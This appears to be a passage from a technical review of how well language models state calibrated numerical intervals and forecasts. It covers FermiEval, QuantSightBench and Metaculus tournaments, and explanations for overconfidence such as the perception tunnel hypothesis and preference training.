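A rough calculation shows that such a mistake would produce coverage within the observed range of 9% to 44%. Suppose the true share is 30% and the model's guesses have a median error of 7 points, similar to the best models in the study. A survey of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of 2.8 points. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, an interval extending 2.8 points either side of its guess would contain the true share about 22% of the time. With the wider margin from a survey of 500 people, it would do so about 30% of the time. This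 shows only that the explanation is possible, because ordinary overconfidence could produce the same coverage and neither group gave both wordings to the same model.

The studies also differ in several other ways:

- **Models.** They have no model in common. The models in the later study are mostly newer, and one would expect newer models to do better, so this difference makes the gap more puzzling unless newer models have also become more confident.
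- **Questions.** Averages such as cholesterol or weight vary little from one subgroup to the next, so a moderately wide distribution easily contains them. The share of people with an extreme personality score is harder to place.
- **Answer format.** OPENESTIMATE's direct prompt makes the model propose at least three candidate distributions, calculate the 68% and 95% intervals for each, and consider what they imply. Hobor and colleagues asked for three numbers.
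- **Sample answers.** For proportions, OPENESTIMATE's direct prompt includes an illustrative answer with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of about 9 points. The prompt tells the model not to use these values, but they may still suggest that a wide spread is normal.

An experiment that changed only the phrase "95% confidence interval" would be easy to run and would show how much of the overconfidence comes from the wording of the question. Until someone runs it, the figure of 9% to 44% is best interpreted as what happens when a user asks for an interval without explaining what kind of uncertainty it should express, as many users will do.

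### Intervals from newer models

No published test of recalled population statistics seems to include models released since mid-2026. The closest is *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which tests data analysis rather than recall and covers twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3. Each model gets a short invented story, such as one about irrigation subsidies and soil erosion, and a table of artificial data, which it can analyse by writing and running code. Some tasks ask for the average effect of one variable on another, with a 95% interval. Because the researchers generated the data, they know the true effect exactly.

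In these tests the model cannot rely on recall, and it can calculate its interval instead of judging it. Coverage still fell short of 95% on both of the researchers' exams, one modelled on real-world datasets and one deliberately hard, and every model was weakest on intervals. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred on the truth but too narrow. This is probably partly because many of the tables replace important variables with noisy measurements of them. An analysis that treats these measurements as exact can give a reasonable estimate with too small a standard error.

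GPT-6 Astra did best on the hard exam's questions with a definite answer, passing 90% of them, but came fourth overall because its intervals were worse than its estimates. The evidence on intervals is fairly limited, since the two exams contain only 39 and 93 numerical answers per run and not all of those are intervals.

Leban and colleagues also included questions that nobody could answer from the available information. They gave models credit for saying that these questions were unanswerable, so a missing answer did not always count as a failure. Models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

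## Order-of-magnitude questions and a theory of why the intervals are too narrow

Averages and percentages usually lie within a fairly small range, so even an overconfident model tends to miss them by a limited amount, but the answers to Fermi questions can be almost any size. These questions ask for a rough figure worked out from general knowledge, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. An answer is good enough if it has the right power of ten.

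In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues published FermiEval, a benchmark of 1,000 such questions from Science Olympiad, a US school competition. Half of the questions are for testing and half for fitting corrections. The main tests covered three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (Grok-3-mini in the paper's text, Grok-4-fast in its results table). The prompt allowed brief reasoning and required an interval in whole powers of ten at a confidence level of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%.

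On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. The requested confidence level hardly affected coverage. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. With 500 test questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the lower coverage at 95% may be due to chance.

If the intervals were too narrow by a constant factor, coverage would rise when a model was asked for 99% intervals instead of 90% intervals. For a bell curve, a 99% interval is 1.57 times as wide as a 90% interval. A model whose 90% intervals cover 63% of the answers should therefore cover about 84% with its 99% intervals, but GPT-4o-mini's coverage stayed at 64%.

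Many of the misses were also large. GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals had an interval score of 238, a measure that penalizes each miss according to its distance. If the scores are in powers of ten, as the paper's formula suggests, the average miss was about three powers of ten outside the interval. A few very large misses could account for much of that average, because the benchmark accepts answers from 10^−100 to 10^100.

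Some of the misses may come from errors in the answer key. The key gives 10^13 as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but dividing the state's area by the area of a penny gives about 4 × 10^14. A model that calculated this correctly and answered "10^14 to 10^15" would get no credit. Such errors would also make coverage rise less as intervals widen, because a slightly wider interval still misses an answer that is far off. But they are unlikely to explain a shortfall of 35 points, since another way of getting intervals from GPT-4o-mini covered up to 90% of the same answers.

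### Reading the belief from token probabilities

The other method uses token probabilities instead of a written interval. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reply with a single whole number, the exponent, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. They kept the whole numbers among the 20 most likely tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

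Suppose the result for the weight of all the ants on Earth, in pounds, is this (the figures are invented):

| Exponent | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 10% | 45% | 30% | 8% | 2% |

To build a 90% interval, the researchers include exponents, most probable first, until their combined probability passes 90%. Here 11, 12 and 10 total 85%, and adding 13 brings the total to 93%, so the interval runs from 10^10 to 10^13. The researchers can also flatten or sharpen the probabilities with a "temperature" that they choose using the training questions.

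Coverage with this method was 85% at the 90% level, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%. At the 90% level, its interval score was 33.3, against 27.9 for the written intervals (lower is better). The token method scored worse despite having far fewer misses, so its intervals must have been much wider or its remaining misses much larger. At 95% and 99%, where the score penalizes misses more heavily, it scored better than the written intervals.

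The written intervals came after some reasoning and the single exponents did not, so the comparison changes both the answer format and the amount of reasoning. A model that has to answer immediately may spread its probability widely because it hasn't worked on the question yet. If it reasons first, its probability can be too concentrated instead. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written "the answer should be C", the probability of the token C mostly reflects that sentence.

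The method also has practical limits. Epstein and colleagues could use it only on GPT-4o-mini, because the other providers did not reveal enough token probabilities. Reading only the first token probably also fails for negative exponents, since a minus sign doesn't determine the number after it. In a test that used token probabilities to choose what information to gather, *Depth or Description?* (2026) found that 94.7% of the probabilities from a Gemma model were below 1% or above 99%. With such extreme probabilities, a 95% interval would often be a single exponent.

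Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to this approach. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that imitates text would give "heads" the probability with which people write it. A model trained to answer correctly should give "heads" a probability of 100%, because heads is always the better guess. Neither figure is the chance that the coin lands heads. Wagner and Abend conclude that users should ask the model to state the probability, a method that did badly on FermiEval.

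*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree on which method works better, and that the result can depend on how researchers measure it, even for identical answers. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in most of their comparisons on GPT-4o and two Llama models. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) measured how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the token probability was higher for the right one 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the test. For confidence stated as a number, the range was 51% to 68%, where 50% is chance. Token probabilities may therefore be better for sorting answers by reliability, even if they need adjusting before anyone uses them as probabilities.

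### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose the "perception tunnel" hypothesis to explain the flat coverage. Under this hypothesis, a model has a full probability distribution for the answer, based on all the information it has. In each query, however, it has access to only one continuous slice of that distribution, which starts at a random place and contains a fixed share b of the probability. The model treats this slice as the whole distribution and correctly reports the slice's quantiles.

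Take b = 0.65 and a request for a 90% interval. If the slice starts at the 10th percentile of the full belief, it ends at the 75th. The model leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, which is 3.25 points of the full belief. The interval therefore runs from the 13.25th to the 71.75th percentile and contains 58.5% of the full belief. With another starting point, both ends shift by the same amount and the share stays at 58.5%. In general,

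coverage = b × nominal level,

as long as the full belief is itself well calibrated. (The paper's appendix divides by b at this step, which is a slip, since the result would be more than 100%.)

The next table compares GPT-4o-mini's coverage with this formula and with intervals that are too narrow by a constant factor:

| Requested level | Observed | Tunnel, b = 0.65 | Constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
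| 90% | 63% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 61.8% | 71% |
| 99% | 64% | 64.4% | 84% |

The tunnel fits much better than the constant factor, but b = 0.65 was estimated from the same data. A simpler rule, that the model's intervals cover 62% whatever level is requested, fits even better on average. Its predictions are off by 1, 3 and 2 points, compared with 4.5, 2.8 and 0.4 for the tunnel. With 500 questions, differences this small are weak evidence.

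Testing lower confidence levels would distinguish the two ideas. For a 50% interval, the tunnel theory predicts 32.5% coverage, while a model that ignores the requested level would still cover about 62% and look underconfident. FermiEval has no level below 90%, but the next section gives coverage by requested level for forecasts.

The hypothesis is also flexible, because b can differ between models and questions. It can fit the gap in coverage that Hobor and colleagues found between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a b of 0.10 for Haiku and 0.45 for Opus, but it doesn't explain why b would be so much lower for Haiku. Haiku's larger errors are a simpler explanation of the gap.

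### What repeated queries would recover

If the hypothesis were true, anyone could repair the intervals by asking the same question many times. With α again standing for the probability left outside the interval, the repair works like this:

1. The start of the slice is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − b, measured in probability.
2. The model's lower bound lies bα/2 above the start of the slice.
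3. Collect the lower bounds from many queries and take their α/2 quantile. For the start of the slice, that quantile is (α/2)(1 − b).
4. The result lies at (α/2)(1 − b) + bα/2 = α/2 of the full belief, which is exactly where the lower bound should be.

The same argument works for the upper bounds, with the quantile 1 − α/2. Since b cancels out, the analyst doesn't need to know it. With b = 0.65 and α = 0.10, the lower bounds are spread evenly from the 3.25th to the 38.25th percentile of the full belief, and the point 5% of the way along that range is the full belief's 5th percentile.

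For a 99% interval, the analyst needs to find the value that only 1 in 200 lower bounds falls below, which takes at least several hundred queries per question. Epstein and colleagues prove that the repair works if their hypothesis is true, but they report no experiment that uses the repair.

Repeated queries could also test the hypothesis directly. If the full belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one power of ten, the lower bound of a 90% interval should vary by about one and a half powers of ten between queries, and the upper bound should move with it. Nearly identical bounds on every query would contradict the hypothesis.

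### Is the full belief sound?

Everything so far assumes that the model's full belief is well calibrated and that only its view of that belief is too narrow. Some evidence suggests that models have a wider distribution than a single answer reveals. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, series of numbers to continue. They trained a small network to predict the spread of its answers from its internal activations before it wrote anything. The network's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the answers that Llama gave in repeated tries. This doesn't show that the distribution is well calibrated, because the intervals were compared with the model's own answers, which can vary widely and still all be wrong in the same direction.

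The main threat to the repair is a belief centred too far from the truth. Suppose a model's full belief about an exponent is centred on 11 with a standard deviation of 1, and the truth is 14. Even if repeated questions recovered this belief perfectly, the 95% interval would run from about 9 to 13 and miss the truth. The low guesses on health percentages that Hobor and colleagues found look like this kind of error, unless mistaken units caused them. A later section reports how strongly errors are correlated between repeated answers.

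Tests that repeat ordinary questions support the same conclusion. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked GPT-3.5 each question five times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. On school arithmetic, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 93% of the time, up from 55% when the model stated its confidence in a single answer. On professional law, the figure rose only from 52% to 66%. This makes sense if arithmetic mistakes are mostly slips that differ between attempts, while a gap in legal knowledge produces the same wrong answer each time. Asking more than five times helped a little more before the gains levelled off.

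The tunnel theory also does not easily explain an experiment in which models gave their confidence in a fixed range, rather than a range for a fixed confidence. Michael and colleagues gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 the sex and current age of an American and asked for the age at death, along with the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They could calculate the correct probabilities from US life tables. On average, the models were overconfident about the 1-year range (34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%) but underconfident about the 20-year range (80.5% against 92.0%). A model that could use only a slice of its belief should generally be overconfident about the wide range too, because that range would contain most or all of the slice.

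Instead, the stated probabilities changed too little as the range widened. On FermiEval, the width of the intervals seems to have changed too little as the requested probability rose. Both results could arise because the models relate width to probability poorly. If so, newer models may have less of this weakness. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and 0.48 for the other six. Some of the reasoning models were probably recalling the life tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of this on 71% of the questions. But two Claude reasoning models showed almost no signs of it and still did much better than most of the non-reasoning models.

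Epstein and colleagues offer a second version of the tunnel idea that depends less on a sound belief. When a model reasons in writing, it has to commit to intermediate guesses. On the ant question, it might write down a number of ants and an average weight, then multiply them as if both were measured facts. The final range reflects only the uncertainty left after these guesses, not the possibility that they were wrong. Combining many separate lines of reasoning should restore the missing uncertainty, at least where their guesses differ. The paper states this idea mathematically but doesn't test it.

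### Habits of human writing

Another explanation is that models imitate how people express certainty. Xiong and colleagues suggested this after finding that GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Michael and colleagues found the same rounding in newer models. Multiples of 5 made up 91.4% of the stated confidences from models without a reasoning step and 61.1% of those from reasoning models, but fewer than 1% of the token probabilities.

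Rounding is good evidence that models copy the form of human estimates, but weaker evidence that they copy the width. People who write "between 10 and 20 million" rarely attach a probability, so a model that copied such ranges might well give the same one whether the prompt asked for 90% or 99%. Such copying would explain FermiEval's flat coverage at least as well as the tunnel theory does. However, none of these studies compares the ranges that models give with the ranges in their training text.

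### Training on human preferences

After learning from text, most models go through further training in which people, or a "reward model" that imitates their judgements, rate the answers. If raters give lower ratings to answers that express doubt, models will learn to leave it out.

Two papers provide direct evidence of the dislike of expressed uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with expressions of certainty, and −1.86 to statements with expressions of doubt. Human raters showed no preference for expressions of certainty, but they too marked down expressions of doubt. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, even for answers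 that the original raters had rejected.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this later training. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between token probabilities and accuracy grew from about 6 points to 22. Part of this increase comes from the chat format, which the researchers also tested separately. The rest could come from any stage of the later training, not only from training on human preferences.

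For stated percentages, the average gap rose from about 39 points to 61 after the models were trained to please raters. That training made the problem worse, but it can't be the only cause, because the gap was already large. The experiments also measured confidence in a given answer rather than the width of an interval. Raters who dislike "I'm not sure" may not object to a wide interval, and none of the studies tested whether they do.

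### Standing by an answer

Stated confidence may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer. Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence, and later asked them whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In nearly every test, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other.

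Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related effect. The model's stated confidence in an answer was 18 percentage points higher on average when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own than when the same answer appeared to come from the user.

A model that picks a best guess before setting bounds around it could make its intervals too narrow because it is committed to that guess. One could test this by asking for the range in a new conversation and presenting the best guess as someone else's. If the intervals became wider and covered more of the true values, commitment to the guess would explain part of the overconfidence.

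## Forecasts of future quantities

The questions in the earlier sections already had answers when the researchers asked them, so a model may have done well by recalling its training data. A model asked in March 2026 for the average US gasoline price in April could not have recalled the answer, because it did not exist yet. Such questions also carry uncertainty that no amount of knowledge can remove. Complete survey data would give the average weight of a subgroup exactly, but even the best-informed trader can't state next month's gasoline price exactly.

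Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test models on questions whose answers are already public but became known after the model's training data ended. The model can search a frozen archive of older documents. It could still recall or look up the answer unless both the training text and the archive end before the answer was known.

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, asks each question in its benchmark Bench to the Future 3 as of a date in late April or May 2026. Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff of May 2026, so it could have seen some of the outcomes. To check, FutureSearch tested the model on five events from that month, such as the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, and the model got none right. Its lead over other models was also no larger on the questions that resolved soonest after the cutoff, where leaked answers would have helped most.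 FutureSearch couldn't rule out that more recent news in the training data helped the model search for the right things. Asking a model for its cutoff is not a reliable check. Of three models whose makers publish no cutoff, two gave a date months away from the one FutureSearch measured, and the third gave none.

### A thousand numbers from the news

QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026, is the main test of the intervals that language models give for future quantities. An automated pipeline generated its 1,000 questions from news articles, and the questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter are on business, finance and technology, and the rest cover subjects such as politics, transport, sport and crime. The benchmark's archive holds about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. Qin and Andriushchenko included only models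 with a documented knowledge cutoff before September 2025.

In the main test, each of the eleven models could search the archive as often as it wanted, with up to five articles per search. It then gave a lower bound, a median and an upper bound for a 90% interval. The prompt told the model to use wide intervals if it found nothing relevant. These are the coverage figures for eight of the models:

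| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

A forecaster calibrated at 90% would miss about 100 of the 1,000 answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 209 and DeepSeek missed 385. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 3 percentage points, which leaves the order of the top few models uncertain but is too small to explain the shortfall from 90%.

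This is still much better than the 9% to 44% that Hobor and colleagues found for 95% intervals on population statistics. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search tool can't explain the difference, because Sonnet did about as well on QuantSightBench with only a short background text. The prompts may explain some of it, since one used the term "confidence interval" and the other used "prediction interval" and described the model as a "calibrated forecasting assistant". In any case, a model doesn't seem to have a fixed degree of overconfidence that an analyst could correct for.

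QuantSightBench does not compare the models with human forecasters or with a simple statistical rule, such as last year's figure plus or minus its usual yearly change. This makes it hard to tell whether 79% is a poor result for these questions or better than most people would achieve.

### How far the misses fell from the truth

On the log interval score, where lower is better, GPT-5.4 scored 7.32 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.00. For comparison, a calibrated forecaster whose intervals run from half the median to twice the median would score about 1.7 if its errors were normally distributed on the log scale.

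Most of GPT-5.4's score must come from intervals that missed the true value. If its intervals also spanned a factor of four, their width would contribute only 1.4 points. The remaining 5.9 points would mean that its intervals typically missed by a factor of more than three. Even if the intervals spanned a factor of ten, the typical miss would be by a factor of 2.8.

Either GPT-5.4 was often far off, or a few absurd answers dominate the average. Mistaken units could easily cause the second. One sample question asks for the annual climate finance commitment of developed nations, and its answer is "300", in billions of dollars. The printed question gives no unit, although the prompt tells the model to use the one in the resolution criteria. A model that wrote out the full dollar amount would be off by a factor of a billion, incurring a penalty of about 414 points. Seventeen such answers in 1,000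 would add 7 points to the average. A median score, or a count of misses by more than a factor of 100, would show which explanation is right.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Sonnet 4.5 had moderate coverage and a rather high score, which Qin and Andriushchenko interpret as a sign that its intervals are wide but still miss the true value. Intervals of ordinary width that miss by a lot can also produce a high score.

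Coverage was lower when the answers were large. Most models covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. The researchers conclude that models have trouble with scale. That may be right, but small answers are also easier to cover. An interval from 3 to 8 contains six of the ten whole numbers between 1 and 10, but a city's budget has far more possible values. People also usually write large quantities in thousands or millions, so unit mistakes should be more common with them.

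Another problem is that Qin and Andriushchenko sorted the questions by true value, which puts the quantities that turned out unexpectedly high into the higher groups. Forecasts in those groups will look too low even if the forecaster is calibrated. The effect is probably modest because the groups are wide, but sorting by the forecast would have avoided it.

### Intervals at 80%, 90% and 95%

The perception tunnel hypothesis of Epstein and colleagues predicts that coverage is a fixed fraction b of the requested level. QuantSightBench offers a partial test because it requested intervals at three levels from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Coverage fell short at each level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. The models widened their intervals for the higher levels, but not enough.

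The table shows what three explanations predict for an invented model that covers 72% when asked for 90%, with the shortfall in brackets:

| Requested level | Too narrow by a constant factor | Tunnel, b = 0.8 | Requested level ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% (20) | 64% (16) | 72% (8) |
| 90% | 72% (18) | 72% (18) | 72% (18) |
| 95% | 80% (15) | 76% (19) | 72% (23) |

If errors roughly follow a bell curve, a growing shortfall is evidence against the constant factor. The models also widened their intervals, so they didn't ignore the level. The remaining explanations are the tunnel, or something between the last two columns.

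However, a more ordinary explanation would produce the same numbers as the tunnel. Suppose the model's intervals always miss on a fifth of the questions, because it misreads the unit or the definition or because the answer key is wrong, and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest. Its coverage would then be 0.8 times the requested level. In that case, repeating each question many times and combining the bounds, as Epstein and colleagues propose, would help little, and the remedy would be better questions. The three requested levels are also close together, and none is low enough to distinguish the tunnel from a model that adjusts the width of its intervals too little.

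The log interval score improved at higher confidence levels for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, and worsened for Gemini 3 Pro. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the improvement to wider intervals, which they say reduced the penalties for misses by more than they added in width. This is a little puzzling, because the multiplier on misses should double from 20 to 40 between the 90% and 95% levels. For a forecaster who states half the correct standard deviation, the score would worsen from 6.3 to 8.9 correct standard deviations. It would improve to 5.4 if the multiplier stayed at 20. So either the wider intervals eliminated some enormous misses or the scores at different levels use the same multiplier. Until that is clear, the scores are weak evidence that models do better when asked for more confidence.

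### Had the answers already settled?

Qin and Andriushchenko filtered out questions that a model could answer by simple recall or calculation, but the three sample questions they print suggest that some remained.

One is the climate finance question, which is about a promise that already existed. Governments agreed on the figure of 300 billion dollars a year at the COP29 summit in November 2024, before the archive begins. The question looks like a forecast because it is worded as a commitment "by 2035".

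Another sample question is how many deaths had been confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India Flight 171. The plane crashed in June 2025, so the archive covers more than two months of reporting on it. After the end of August, the toll could change only slightly, for example if an injured person died or the authorities corrected the count. The main difficulty is finding the latest figure and deciding whether it includes people killed on the ground.

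The last question, on the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, was more open. But its answer, 117.6 million ounces, can hardly be a final figure, because the benchmark's questions resolved by January 2026 and full-year accounts of a world market take longer to compile. It is more likely an analyst's estimate. If the analyst published it before September, the model's task was to find that estimate rather than forecast the actual deficit.

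Three examples chosen for illustration can't show how common such questions are. If they are common, the benchmark overstates how well the models forecast. Suppose a quarter of the questions were practically settled and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 97% of those. Its coverage on the real forecasts would then be about 73%, compared with 79% across all questions.

Another feature of the design probably has the opposite effect, lowering coverage. The pipeline wrote its questions from articles that report the outcome, and newspapers are more likely to report surprising numbers than expected ones. Its questions therefore probably have more surprising answers than those an analyst would ask in advance, and surprises lower coverage. The size of either effect is unknown, but dating a random sample of 100 questions by hand would at least determine the size of the first.

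### Did the models widen their intervals when they knew less?

Qin and Andriushchenko report that all the models gave wider intervals when their errors were larger. They divided both the interval widths and the errors by the true values, which they say ensures that the link reflects real adjustments for uncertainty.

The division can actually create the link. Imagine a model that answers "50 to 150" to every question, so that its interval is always 100 wide with a midpoint of 100:

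| True value | Width ÷ truth | Error ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

This model adjusts nothing, yet its relative width and relative error rise together because both are divided by the same small number. The pattern breaks down for true values well above 100, but the ratios there are small, so the larger ratios from smaller true values dominate a plot or an average.

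Using the midpoint adds to the problem. For an interval from 10 to 1,000, the midpoint is 505, although the forecaster's median might be 100. If the true value is also 100, the median is right, but the analysis records an error of 405. Wide, lopsided intervals therefore get large errors automatically. The prompt asked every model for a median, so the researchers could have used that instead. They could also have compared the width and the error on a log scale without dividing by the true value.

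Models in the benchmark chose how often to search, and they presumably searched more when a question was hard. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. If the intervals had widened enough to match the difficulty, coverage would have been the same in both groups. Part of the gap could come from weaker models searching more often, since the figures pool all eleven models. Still, the number of searches seems to reflect uncertainty that the stated intervals leave out, and an analyst could use it to decide which forecasts to check.

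### Yes-or-no questions and the tournaments

By late 2026, AI systems had almost caught up with skilled humans on questions that ask for a probability. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares bots with its professional forecasters in its FutureEval series. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in most tournaments by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points.

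For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave it 60%, a gap of 20 points means the bots gave it 49%, and a gap of 0.26 points means they gave it 59.8%. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, similarly reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. Some ForecastBench questions come from databases of stock prices or economic statistics, but models answer with probabilities, according to the research group Epoch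 AI.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity, objecting that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or merely aggregate market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but *The copier line* gives the objection some support. It reports that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares the bots' high rankings in another Metaculus contest to results from exhibition matches, despite working with a company that makes one of the bots.

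These tournaments include few numerical questions, and their headline figures combine them with other question types. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports each type separately for the spring 2026 season. The bots were behind by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but ahead by 3.47 on 21 numerical questions. A year earlier, they were 23.2 points behind on numerical questions. Metaculus warns against putting much weight on samples this small and gives no margin of error for the numerical result.

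Even a solid lead on these 21 questions would not contradict QuantSightBench. Metaculus sets a lower and an upper limit for each numerical question, such as 0 to 150 for the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month. The limits give the bots a rough size for the answer, and the models on QuantSightBench may have failed most badly at estimating that size. The platform also rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the limits, so the worst numerical answers never count.

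The bot team's forecast is also an average of up to ten distributions, and such an average is wider than its typical member. If ten bots forecast a gasoline price, each with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and their central guesses also have a standard deviation of 10 cents, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 14 cents. Averaging can therefore correct some overconfidence even if every bot's distribution is too narrow. The professionals' forecasts are averaged in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it reveals little about the interval that one model gives to one user.

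### What good probabilities imply for intervals

FutureSearch tested newer models than QuantSightBench did, and scored 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 numerical ones separately. Lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.137 | 0.130 |
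| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.147 | 0.152 |

The first column gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The second gives a version of the ranked probability score, which is closely related to the CRPS. Because the two columns use different scores, only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Claude Opus 5 was clearly better than GPT-6 Astra on yes-or-no questions but about equal to it on numerical ones. Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equal on yes-or-no questions, but Muse Spark did worse on numerical ones. The margins of error in the numerical column are about 0.012, so some of this pattern could be chance, but it suggests that a model's rank on yes-or-no questions is only a rough guide to its skill on numerical ones.

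FutureSearch publishes a calibration chart for the yes-or-no questions but doesn't report how often the intervals for the numerical questions contain the true value. The ranked probability score combines accuracy with how well the width of the intervals matches the actual uncertainty, so a model with accurate guesses can score well even if its intervals are too narrow.

In principle, probabilities and intervals express the same belief. The probability that gasoline will cost more than $4.50 in April is one point on the distribution that an interval summarises. An analyst could ask a model for this probability at many different prices and find the two where the answer is 95% and 5%, which are the ends of a 90% interval. If the model's probabilities are good at every threshold, the interval will be good too.

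Tournament results don't show that this condition holds. The ends of a 90% interval depend on probabilities near 5%, where errors have little effect on the usual scores. Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover only 75% of the true values, with 12.5% falling beyond each end. Its forecast that a quantity will exceed the upper end would be 5%, when the right probability is 12.5%. This error raises the expected Brier score from 0.109 to 0.115. That 0.006 difference is about as large as the gap between the two best entries on FutureSearch's overall ranking, but it would arise only on questions about the tails. A model could therefore be severely overconfident by the standards of QuantSightBench and remain near the top of a yes-or-no leaderboard.

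A yes-or-no question gives a model information about the scale of the quantity. A threshold of $4.50 suggests that the question's writer considers that price neither absurd nor certain, and a market price, where there is one, is already a forecast. A model asked for an interval has to work out the scale itself. Asking a model about thresholds across a wide range, and comparing its answers with the interval it states directly, would show whether the weakness lies in its beliefs or in how it turns them into bounds.

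In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI equal to the best humans on traditional forecasting questions and its performance on other kinds of questions an open problem. Two planned tests will require numerical forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute announced plans to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in the fall of 2026, along with a new round of superforecasts. In the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, entrants will forecast the effects that randomised trials in social science will measure.

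## What changes when the prompt or the settings change

Someone who asks a model for an estimate has to choose the wording, the reasoning effort, and whether the model can search the web. The tests described so far differ in several of these choices at once, so comparing them can't show which choice matters. Some of the same researchers also ran smaller experiments in which they changed one thing and kept the models and questions the same.

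### Reasoning effort

Hobor and colleagues asked nine reasoning models their population questions at up to three levels of effort. With all the models pooled, neither coverage (p = 0.25) nor the negative log-likelihood (p = 0.22) varied significantly with effort. Effort significantly affected the log-likelihood for four of the nine models, but in different directions. The researchers conclude that extra reasoning brings no consistent benefit.

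The median errors suggest that the effect depends on which company made the model:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% | 39.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 69.4% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.8% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 24.1% | 24.4% |

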